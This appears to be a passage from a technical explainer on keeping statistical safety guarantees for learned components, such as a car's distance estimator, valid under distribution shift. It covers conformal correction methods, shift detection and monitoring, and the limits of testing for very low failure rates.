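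Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five input variables. They split the data at random 5,000 times and created a covariate shift by sampling some test cases more often than others. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Reweighting with the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%. Coverage also varied more between splits, by the amount expected from the smaller effective sample.

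In practice the engineers don't know the true ratio, but they can estimate it by training a classifier to tell inputs in use from inputs in testing. If the classifier gives x a probability p of coming from use, then p/(1 − p) estimates the ratio up to a constant factor, which the method doesn't need. In the wing-noise experiment, two kinds of classifier each gave an average coverage of 91.0%. But this was an easy case, with five inputs and a shift whose form exactly suited one of the classifiers. Even so, the other classifier sometimes gave a probability of 1 that a case came from the new data, which would make the weight infinite, so the researchers capped its probabilities at 0.99.

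The classifier that separated Lee's two periods of supply-chain records nearly perfectly would have left almost no old case with a useful weight, and camera images would usually have the same problem. When the whole shift comes from a few known variables, such as weather and time of day, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using the ratio for those variables alone. The engineers can do this provided that the images within each kind of weather haven't changed. Barber and colleagues point out that the reweighted method loses its guarantee if the ratio is wrong, even when no shift has happened.

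The correction for label shift has the same form, but replaces the ratio for inputs with a ratio of label frequencies, P(y) in use over P(y) in testing. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats both corrections as one method. To correct for label shift, engineers need to know how often each label occurs in use, which is hard to learn without labeled data. With only a few classes, they can avoid estimating these frequencies by calibrating each class separately, because pure label shift doesn't change the distribution of scores within a class.

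### Giving recent cases more weight

A density ratio requires the engineers to know how the distribution has changed. If they know only that it drifts, they can choose fixed weights in advance. Barber and colleagues give calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for example 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before it, and so on. The new case gets a weight of 1, again at an infinite score. With these weights, their bound for independent cases that drift becomes

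coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case. This holds for any kind of shift, conditional shift included, and costs no coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable.

Suppose the distance grows by 0.0005 with each step back in time, so the oldest of 500 approaches is at a distance of 0.25. The bound then allows a loss of 25 percentage points with equal weights and about 9.6 with the decaying weights.

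The effective sample size falls from 500 to about 196. The new case holds about 1% of the total weight, so any target error rate below 1% gives an infinite threshold. An engineer who wants one failure in 1,000 must keep the weight of old cases high, which means relying on data from long ago. Giving all old cases zero weight removes the loss of coverage entirely, but the prediction set then contains every possible answer. Engineers also can't compute the bound from their data, because the distances dᵢ are unknown. Barber and colleagues suggest that a rough idea of the drift is enough to choose sensible weights, but it doesn't give engineers a number they could put in a safety case.

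### Bounds for every nearby distribution

Engineers can also seek a guarantee that holds for all distributions within a chosen distance of the tested one, without specifying the new distribution. To keep the error rate at or below 10% after any shift of up to 0.05 in total variation distance, they calibrate for 5%. With 500 approaches, this moves the threshold from the 451st to the 476th smallest score.

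Correcting for the largest shift requires knowing its size, and it makes the prediction sets wider even when no shift happens. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method of this kind by Cauchois and colleagues that uses a broader family of distances. According to the paper, the method has no data from which to estimate the size of the shift, so it must use one fixed, conservative threshold. The chosen bound on the shift must also be smaller than the tolerated error rate. For a target of one failure in 1,000, a shift of 0.001 uses up the whole allowance.

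Total variation distance counts a slightly altered image as a completely different one. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the average amount by which inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. If this is at most ρ, their bound is

average loss in use ≤ average loss in testing + ρ · L,

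where the loss measures how bad an error is and L limits how fast the loss can change as the input changes. Verification tools for neural networks can supply the network's contribution to L, which makes this one of the few places where a proof about a network enters a statistical bound directly.

Gokavarapu and colleagues state the bound for covariate shift, but their proof doesn't account for neighbouring inputs that have different right answers. For example, if a network always reports 40 metres, its output never changes, so L is zero and the bound implies that no covariate shift can increase its average loss. But its errors grow when the car moves to streets where the obstacles are closer. The bound does hold when each input changes slightly and keeps its right answer, as with dirt on the lens or an adversary's small alterations to an image.

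Even then the bound may be too loose to use. Suppose the loss rises linearly from 0 when the estimate is 1 metre too long to 1 when it is 2 metres too long, so the average loss is never below the failure rate. In an invented example, the average loss in testing is 0.001, the images move by 0.1 on average, and the verification tool shows that the estimate changes by at most 2 metres per unit of movement. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.001 + 0.1 × 2, or about 20%.

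### Adjusting the error level during use

If a system learns the right answer soon after each prediction, it can correct itself without any model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès adjust the error level after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used to build the t-th prediction set, errₜ is 1 if that set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the level and widens the next set, while a success narrows it slightly. A larger γ makes the method react faster, but it also makes the sets swing between too narrow and too wide.

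They prove that after T cases the observed error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

This holds for any sequence of data, including one an adversary picks. The proof sums the updates and uses the fact that αₜ can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because a level below 0 produces a set that contains every answer and so cannot miss.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value that Gibbs and Candès used, the observed error rate after T cases can differ from the target by at most 181/T. This still allows an error rate of 46% after 500 cases, and the limit falls to one percentage point only after about 18,000. If the braking car used this method and conditions changed badly on the first day, it could misjudge 23 approaches in a row before the sets became wide enough to contain every distance.

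For a target of one failure in 1,000, a single failure pushes the level so far below zero that the next 799 sets contain every distance. The method responds only after an error, so it does nothing to prevent a harmful first one. Like ordinary coverage, the long-run rate is also an average over conditions, so it can meet the target even if the car fails on every night approach.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock prices, where a missed prediction is tolerable and the right answer arrives the next day. They show four of twelve stocks, chosen because the ordinary method clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the ordinary method lost coverage in the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if errors were independent and occurred at the target rate. These figures are averages over two years of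 trading, so they give little evidence about coverage in any single week.

Gibbs and Candès also give results about coverage at individual moments, but those need more assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), which builds on their method, calls two of those assumptions "clearly problematic" because under a shift the model and its reference scores should be refitted to recent data. The long-run bound doesn't need these assumptions, but it does need the right answers to arrive promptly, and a customer's car has no second instrument to provide them.

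### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Cars in use can collect millions of images cheaply, but measuring true distances or labelling every object is expensive. Unlabelled images help estimate P(x), and therefore the weights that correct for covariate shift, but they give no information about P(y | x).

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any method can do with unlimited labelled data from the old environment and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new one. The prediction sets must reach the coverage target in every class separately.

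Suppose the network classifies the obstacle ahead, and the new city has many small enclosed vehicles that look like tiny cars. They might all be tiny cars, or some might be pedal vehicles that count as cyclists. The images are the same in both cases, so any method without new labels must produce the same sets in both. To cover cyclists in the second case, it has to include "cyclist" for many of these vehicles, which makes the sets needlessly large in the first. Randomizing the method or collecting more unlabeled images doesn't help. A method can always keep its coverage by listing every class, so the theorem concerns how large the sets must be.

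Han and colleagues describe this result as consistent with earlier lower bounds on carrying a model from one distribution to another, given by Ben-David and colleagues in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). The corrections for covariate and label shift still work when their assumptions hold, because those assumptions rule out one of the two cities. But an engineer cannot confirm the assumptions from unlabelled images, so one who reweights data needs some other reason to believe that P(y | x) has stayed the same, such as knowledge of the camera and the vehicles on the road.

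Labelled cases from the new environment remove the problem, and Han and colleagues calculate how many a developer needs. For K classes and thresholds accurate to within ε, the total grows in proportion to K · log K / ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. For simultaneous coverage of 1 − α in all classes at confidence 1 − δ, the smallest number per class that gives any finite threshold is

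ln(δ / 2K) / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

With 60 classes, 90% coverage at 95% confidence requires 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. Raising coverage to 99.9% requires 7,780 per class, or about 467,000 in total. If the labels come from ordinary use, rare classes take much longer to get enough of them. In one simulation with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite when the total number of labels would have been enough if spread evenly across the classes.

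They also tested how well separate thresholds for each class maintain coverage under real shifts when all the labels come from the old environment. The table compares one shared threshold with separate ones at a 90% coverage target.

| Shift | Classes | Worst class, shared threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Average set size, shared to separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions, new people | 60 | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9 to 4.7 |
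| Photographs, corrupted images | 100 | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9 to 13.9 |
| Human actions, different data set and sensor | 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.72 to 0.75 |

Separate thresholds helped in some cases but made almost no difference in the last one, where even overall coverage was only about 50%. For the sketches, the worst class improved, but the average over the weakest tenth of classes fell from 86.9% to 78.0%. According to Han and colleagues, a developer could not have predicted which outcome would occur from any figure available from the old thresholds alone.

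### A certified system that may decline to answer

A system can also decline to answer instead of widening its answer. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that answer only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. The certificate limits the error rate among the answered cases. In the main experiments, at least 90% of the answers must be right, and the probability of wrongly certifying any group of cases must be at most 10%.

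To get a certificate, a developer counts errors in a fresh labelled sample and applies an exact binomial test. A system that meets the target can still fail the test if the sample is too small. Priye and colleagues calculate how many answered test cases are needed for an 80% chance of passing, with the same 90% target but a stricter 5% limit on the chance of wrongly certifying any group. The number depends far more on how close the true error rate is to the permitted 10% than on how many groups there are. If the true error rate is 5%, one group needs 179 cases, while fifty groups need 450 each. If it is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407.

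They then tested what happens when the distribution shifts after certification. They used CLINC150, a public collection of requests to a software assistant, sorted by what the user wants. Out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the listed purposes, made up 6.25% of the data used for certification and 18.18% of the official test set, so the two sets already differed before the researchers introduced any shift. They trained five models, repeated each test 30 times per model, and created two kinds of shift. One raised the share of out-of-scope requests, which is a label shift. The other turned a chosen fraction of confident right answers into errors without changing the inputs, which is a conditional shift.

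| Shift | Correction | Share of answers that were right | Share of requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | none | 75.3% | not reported |
| 30% out of scope | reweighting with exact frequencies | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | reweighting with estimated frequencies | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% conditional shift | new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% conditional shift | new labels | no certificate | 0% |

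With 30% of requests out of scope, the uncorrected system had an error rate of almost 25%, against a certified limit of 10%. Reweighting with the exact frequencies restored the promised precision, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered more but missed the 90% target. A developer who can only estimate the new frequencies could therefore end up with a corrected certificate that is still wrong.

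Reweighting cannot correct a conditional shift, because the input distribution is unchanged and every density ratio is 1. Only new labels helped. At 5% severity, they restored the target by roughly halving the share of requests answered. At 10% severity, no repetition produced a certificate, which is correct because turning a tenth of the confident right answers into errors already uses up the whole permitted error rate.

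The shifts were artificial, and the precision figures exclude repetitions in which the system answered nothing. The percentages would differ for other data. Declining to answer is easier for a software assistant than for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, which has to brake or keep going.

### A separate guarantee for each condition

Most of these corrections try to repair one average failure rate after the mix of inputs changes. Engineers can instead certify a rate for each condition and leave the mix out of the guarantee. If the component fails on at most a share p_c of approaches in condition c, and that condition makes up a share q_c of driving, then

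overall failure rate ≤ q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … .

The tests supply the limits p_c and the car's operator supplies the local frequencies q_c, as in the earlier calculation for the dry and rainy regions. If the frequencies are unknown, the largest p_c is a limit for every mix.

This handles changes in the mix of listed conditions without density ratios for images, but it takes many more tests. Four kinds of weather, three of light, five of road and four speed ranges make 240 combinations. The engineers need about 8,470 failure-free tests in each combination, or roughly two million in total, to show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000 in all of them at once. Showing the same limit for only the average failure rate takes 3,000 failure-free tests.

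Merging combinations reduces the number of tests needed, but the merged groups may no longer be meaningful to the people who use the guarantee. To keep the groups meaningful, Priye and colleagues forbade merging across the 18 named scenarios in another collection of requests. This reduced the share of requests that the system could answer with a certificate by 17 to 25 percentage points.

The harder problem is that someone must write the list of conditions before testing begins. The car's engineers could list rain, darkness and motorways, but they would have had no reason to include trailers with mirrored doors before anyone built one. Approaching such a trailer on a dry day would count as "dry, daylight, motorway", and the limit for that condition would be wrong even though the tests behind it were sound. The same problem arises with the small van, because it isn't on the list and its images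 look like those of a vehicle the engineers tested thoroughly.

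## Detecting a shift while the system runs

Engineers can correct a guarantee for a shift only after they know that one has happened. A monitor that runs alongside the learned component can sometimes tell them, but different monitors answer different questions:

- Is this input unusual?
- Has the input distribution changed?
- Is the component now wrong more often?

The answers differ for four things that might happen to the braking car.

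| Event | Unusual inputs? | Changed distribution? | More errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car meets one lorry carrying a boat, in traffic like that of the tests | Yes | No | No |
| A new lens alters every image but barely affects the estimates | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car moves from the dry region to the rainy one | No | Yes | Yes |
| The small copy of the popular van becomes common | No | Barely | Yes |

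In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzag lines across them did not consistently push the error rate past their limit. Moving the digits within the image did, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

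### Scoring a single input

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to determine whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) lists several scores for this, including the network's highest class probability, the density that a separate model gives to the input, and the input's distance from the training data. For a distance score, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance from the new image's list to the nearest list from training.

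The score can be computed immediately, without knowing the right answer, so the car could act on it before making a mistake. The engineers still have to choose a threshold. If 1% of ordinary approaches score above it, a car that makes 50 approaches a day gets a false alarm every two days on average.

False alarms also distort any count of unusual inputs. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues correct for this with a formula from medical screening. If a is the observed alarm rate, d the share of unusual inputs that the detector catches and f the share of ordinary inputs that it flags, then

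share of unusual inputs = (a − f) / (d − f).

With d = 80%, f = 5% and an alarm rate of 8%, the share of unusual inputs is 0.03/0.75, or 4%. Of 80 alarms in 1,000 inputs, 48 are false. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues then estimate the network's current accuracy by weighting its accuracy on ordinary and unusual inputs by their shares. On five image data sets, the estimates were typically off by between 0.01 and 0.1. Estimates this close are useful for a network that is right 80% of the time, but an error of 0.01 is ten times a permitted failure rate of one in 1,000. The formula also needs the value of d for the shift that actually occurs, but engineers can measure d only on unusual inputs they have already collected.

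Detection also has mathematical limits. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems, though they add that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen one of the earlier negative results. In their setting, a learner sees only ordinary examples and must later separate ordinary inputs from new ones. Perfect separation is impossible if the same input can come from either source, as with the small van. They prove that even low error can be impossible when no input can come from both, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite set of examples.

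Detection becomes learnable if a gap of known width separates ordinary inputs from new ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure then amounts to a distance score, which accepts an input if it lies within the gap's width of some training example. But covering a range ten times as wide as the gap takes at least five examples for one-dimensional inputs and nearly four billion for ten-dimensional ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and the usual benchmarks have properties that make detection easier. A safety engineer would need evidence that the next new kind of trailer has these properties too.

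### Testing for a change in the inputs

If engineers run a standard statistical test for distribution shift every evening, each run has a small chance of a false alarm, and over the years these chances add up. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a confidence limit had a 10% error rate for a single use, but its error rate soon passed 10% when they rechecked the limit as data arrived.

A martingale test avoids this problem by multiplying evidence over time. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain it as a series of bets. For the car, it could work like this:

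1. Give each new approach a score, such as the largest distance of any of its images from the training images.
2. Compute p, the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. If the approaches are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, for the same reason that every rank is equally likely in conformal prediction.
3. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets that small values of p will be too common. Each approach multiplies her wealth by 1.5 − p, so p = 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and p = 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1.
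4. Raise an alarm when her wealth reaches a chosen level c.

Ville's inequality limits the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches c to at most 1/c if there is no change. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm over the car's life is at most 1%, however often anyone checks. The tests in *WATCH* bet part of the wealth on small values and part on large values, and leave the rest unbet.

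The choice of bet greatly affects how quickly the gambler detects a shift. Suppose mirrored trailers make up 1% of approaches, and each scores higher than all of several thousand calibration approaches. The wait for an alarm, measured in approaches, is roughly ln(c) divided by the average increase per approach in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth. With a bet of the form 1 + s(0.5 − p) and the best possible stake s, the wait is about 31,000 approaches, or 20 months of driving. If the gambler bets only on values of p below 0.001, it is about 280 approaches, or six days. The car meets about 310 mirrored trailers before the alarm in the first case and three in the second. But the engineers must choose the bet before they know what kind of shift will occur.

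A test of this kind also raises alarms for harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger. Young adults are common in the training data and easier to predict, so nobody needs to intervene. Their method therefore runs two tests at once. The first uses only inputs, and when it detects a change, the method estimates density ratios and reweights the calibration data, as in the correction for covariate shift. The second also uses the correct answers, and checks whether the model's errors are still as expected after reweighting. If both tests raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct. If only the second does, the likely cause is a conditional shift, such as one caused by a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

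Prinster and colleagues tried this on records from a US survey of medical spending, with a shift towards easier cases after the 500th of 3,000. Although coverage rose, the ordinary martingale test raised an alarm; the reweighted test did not. On photographs with altered brightness, the reweighted test raised no alarm for a mild change but did for the most severe one.

After reweighting, the limit on false alarms holds only if the estimated density ratio is right, so an alarm can also mean that the estimate is poor. The limit also depends on a condition that the first four versions of the paper left out, without which successive p-values need not be independent. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. The covariate-shift setting of their experiments meets the missing condition, so the experimental results remain valid.

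### Tracking errors with late labels

To find out whether the component is wrong more often, engineers need right answers for at least some cases. For the car, these might come from a few company vehicles that carry the second instrument. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence limit U on the error rate in testing and, after each labelled case in use, a lower confidence limit Lₜ on the error rate there. They raise an alarm when

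Lₜ > U + tolerated increase.

Lₜ is constructed to hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the total probability of a false alarm below a chosen level. The labels can arrive late or in batches. The method makes no assumption about the form of the shift, so it would detect the small van's effect on errors even though the images look ordinary.

If the error rate drifts, the method tracks its average since the start of use, so a long period with few errors can mask a recent rise. Suppose the car fails on one approach in 1,000 for 10,000 approaches and then on one in 100. The average reaches one in 500 only after another 1,250 approaches, even if every failure is known. Starting a new test at every moment solves this, but it needs far more computation and gives a weaker guarantee, which only sets a minimum average time between false alarms. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under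 Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting for the same task and also controls the false-alarm rate.

The documentation of MAPIE, a software library with this kind of monitoring, lists the need for labels as a limitation. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces missing labels with estimates of the model's errors. These estimates can help when errors have visible signs, but an estimator trained on the original vans cannot recognise the small one.

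Labels can also mislead when the system's output changes the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses a hospital warning system that makes high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics. If the treatment works, the patient recovers and a correct warning looks false in the records. The model could therefore seem to get worse because doctors have started to trust it.

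### How long detection takes

Suppose the failure rate rises from p₀ to p₁, and the engineers receive the right answer for every approach. The fastest practical bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by p₁/p₀ after each failure and by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) after each success. The average wait for an alarm is then about

ln(c) / [ p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) ].

The table uses c = 100 and a car that makes 50 approaches a day.

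| Rate before | Rate after | Approaches until alarm | Failures meanwhile | Time for one car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 1,180 | 24 | 24 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 330 | 3 | 7 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 11,900 | 24 | 8 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 119,000 | 24 | 6.5 years |

The test needs about 24 failures to detect a doubling of the failure rate, however rare failures are, because successes carry little information. The wait is therefore longer when failures are rarer. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the engineers know both rates in advance. If the engineers label only 1% of approaches, the wait is 100 times as long. If each label takes a month, every car makes another 1,500 approaches before the alarm.

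A fleet of 1,000 cars that pooled their labels would detect the shift in the last row of the table in less than three days. But the fleet would still have about 24 failures before detecting it, and if the shift affected only one city, data from the other cars would dilute the evidence.

Measured detection delays depend heavily on the type of test. Prinster and colleagues introduced conditional shifts into three data sets and limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. Their martingale test needed an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect the shift, while the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803, partly because the martingale test reacts to any change in the scores, whereas the sequential test raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that errors have increased. The delays were much closer when both methods were designed to guarantee only an average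 of 20,000 cases between false alarms, at 102 to 156 cases for Prinster and colleagues' method and 111 to 193 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's.

Until an alarm is raised, the system keeps running under a guarantee that may already be false. *SafeML* collects a buffer of recent inputs, compares their distribution with that of the training data, and prompts the driver to take over if the difference is large. It also estimates accuracy from this difference, but the estimate can be badly wrong. On one artificial data set, the estimates from five distance measures were between 76% and 99% for a simple classifier whose true average accuracy was 59%.

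Only a single-input score is fast enough to affect the current approach, for example by making the car slow down or widen its 2-metre margin. An alarm from a sequential test comes after the harm has started, so it is more useful for deciding whether to recalibrate the component or withdraw the cars. Neither method replaces a guard that can override a dangerous action.

### Checking whether a proof still applies

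A monitor can also check whether a proof's assumptions still hold. The proof for the braking car assumes that the obstacle stands still, the brakes work as specified and the estimate stays within its margin. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues) proposes a separate monitor for each assumption and a rule that combines their outputs into a single level of confidence that the proof still applies.

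Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor and avoids obstacles. They first work out which assumptions safety depends on at each moment. For example, when the vehicle has detected no obstacle, safety depends on the assumption that it has not missed one, and the accuracy of its distance measurements to obstacles is irrelevant. They record these conditions in a logical formula. A broken assumption does not always lead to an accident, so the combined confidence in the assumptions is meant as a lower limit on the probability of safety.

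Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, tested a simpler version in a detailed simulator, without obstacles. They proved that the vehicle, which a neural network steers, stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe under two assumptions:

- Its position and heading lie in the region where the proof succeeded. A monitor keeps many weighted guesses about the true position and heading, updates them with each measurement, and reports the share of the weight inside the region.
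- The vehicle and its sensors behave like the model in the proof. Another monitor tests whether the latest four observations are consistent with that model.

They calibrated each monitor separately, so that an assumption should hold in about 80% of the moments when its monitor outputs 0.8. They then tried several ways to combine the two monitors' outputs. The simplest is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

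In 194 simulated runs, the vehicle started at different positions and sometimes had a stuck fin. When the assumptions failed, the vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases, so an alarm about them was rarely needless. The product predicted safety with an area under the curve of 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66 for the separate monitors. The stated confidence differed from the frequency of safe outcomes by about 11 percentage points on average, and in the worst range of values it was about 18 points too high. A more cautious calibration removed this overconfidence for the vehicle but increased the average difference to 31 points. In a second test, in which a simulated car has to climb a hill, the same calibration left the product's overconfidence almost unchanged.

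The formal bound on overconfidence is weaker than these results suggest. If the product of the two monitors' confidences is x and each monitor's calibration is off by at most e, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least (x − e)². For a product of 0.9, the guaranteed probability is therefore only 72% with calibration errors of up to 0.05, and only 81% with perfect calibration. Ruchkin and colleagues prove their bounds for two monitors and assume that, for any given value of the product, the two assumptions hold or fail independently.

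Dependence matters most when the formula contains an "or". Suppose the vehicle is safe if at least one of two sonars works, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both sonars fail once in 10,000 times. But if murky water causes all the failures, both fail once in 100. The position paper gives murky water as a shared cause, since a blurred sonar image can produce both false detections and meaningless distances. It recommends monitoring assumptions together when they can fail for the same reason.

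Distribution shift can also affect the monitors. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated them on a random half of their simulated data and tested them on the other half, so the tests covered the same conditions as the calibration. In murkier water than any in the calibration data, a reported confidence of 0.9 may no longer mean a 90% probability. The position monitor also uses a model of the vehicle's motion to update its estimates, so a stuck fin can make it unreliable just when the other assumption fails. Ruchkin and colleagues do not specify how the vehicle should react when confidence falls. It could try to restore confidence or abandon the mission, but it would need to identify the cause of the drop to choose well.

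## Why testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates

Most of the examples so far used failure rates of about one in 1,000, which a few thousand tests can support. Some systems must fail far less often. For the most serious failures in commercial aircraft, engineers aim for about one per billion flight hours, and no feasible amount of testing can show that a system meets that target.

### Where one in a billion comes from

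Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, derive the target failure rate from an aviation requirement. No catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, should be anticipated in the whole operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each. That is up to 1.5 billion hours, so the rate of catastrophic failure can be no higher than about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

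Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that just meets this rate has about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Because an aircraft has many critical systems, they do not consider the requirement unreasonable.

The target for self-driving cars may end up just as strict. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, which at 30 miles per hour is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They think it plausible that the public will want driverless cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would require a rate between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

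### How long the test would take

Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate and has run for t₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an assessor who knows nothing else about it, the probability of another t hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore already have observed a billion failure-free hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, the test would still take 115 years. The rule of three, at 95% confidence, requires three times as long.

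Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion in 1993 with conventional statistics. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a test of one copy would run for more than a million years before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies for 114 years. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

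Testing faster than real time works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second and usually needs most of the time between inputs to process them, so its tests can't run much faster than real time.

A company today could run 100,000 simulators at once and complete a billion simulated hours in about 14 months. The test would be long enough, but its result would hold only for the simulator's input distribution. If the simulator left out a condition that occurs in one hour in a billion and always makes the system fail, the true failure rate would be double the target. Nobody can check a simulator's input distribution that finely.

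Repairing faults as they appear does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli analyzed an experiment in which programmers tested and repaired six programs. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the level needed for flight control, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Frequent faults show up first, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves reliability less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out.

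### Confidence from the design

Aircraft that depend on software do enter service, and Bloomfield and Rushby think their safety record justifies this. In addition to test results, assessors examine how engineers designed and built the software, until they have good reasons to believe that it contains few faults or none. They check that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that any additional code, such as unused parts of a library, does no harm. Software without relevant faults never fails, so confidence that it has none is also confidence that its failure rate is zero.

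In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such confidence could be high enough. If all n past projects that used a development method succeeded and an assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next one succeeds is only (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten projects. Proofs can contain mistakes or rest on a wrong description of the product or its environment. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating such low failure rates in systems that rely on complex software.

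Later researchers asked what an assessor can conclude from a more modest degree of confidence, such as 95%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a program has no relevant faults, and the program then runs for n hours without a failure. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two pieces of evidence and makes the worst possible assumption about everything the assessor doesn't know. Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the result as a rule: after n failure-free hours, another 10n are likely. A simple version of the calculation runs as follows:

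1. With probability 0.95, the program has no faults and never fails.
2. With probability 0.05, it has faults and fails at some unknown rate. Let x be the probability that a faulty program survives the first n hours. It then survives 11n hours with probability x¹¹.
3. Given n failure-free hours, the probability of 10n more is (0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x).
4. The assessor doesn't know x and so uses the value that gives the lowest result. This is x = 0.78, and the result is 96.4%.

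In this worst case, the fault has a 78% chance of causing no failure during the test, but a more than 90% chance of causing one in the next 10n hours. For comparison, the earlier formula for an assessor without prior knowledge gives only 1/11, or 9%.

The table repeats the calculation for other levels of prior confidence and other periods.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | n more hours | 10n more hours | 100n more hours |
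|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 59.6% | 51.6% |
| 5% | 36.5% | 8.6% | 5.4% |

Most of the assurance in the first row comes from examining the design, since testing adds less than four percentage points to the original 95%. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb. As the future period gets longer, the result falls towards the prior confidence, and a weak prior cannot support a strong claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives exact worst-case probabilities of this kind.

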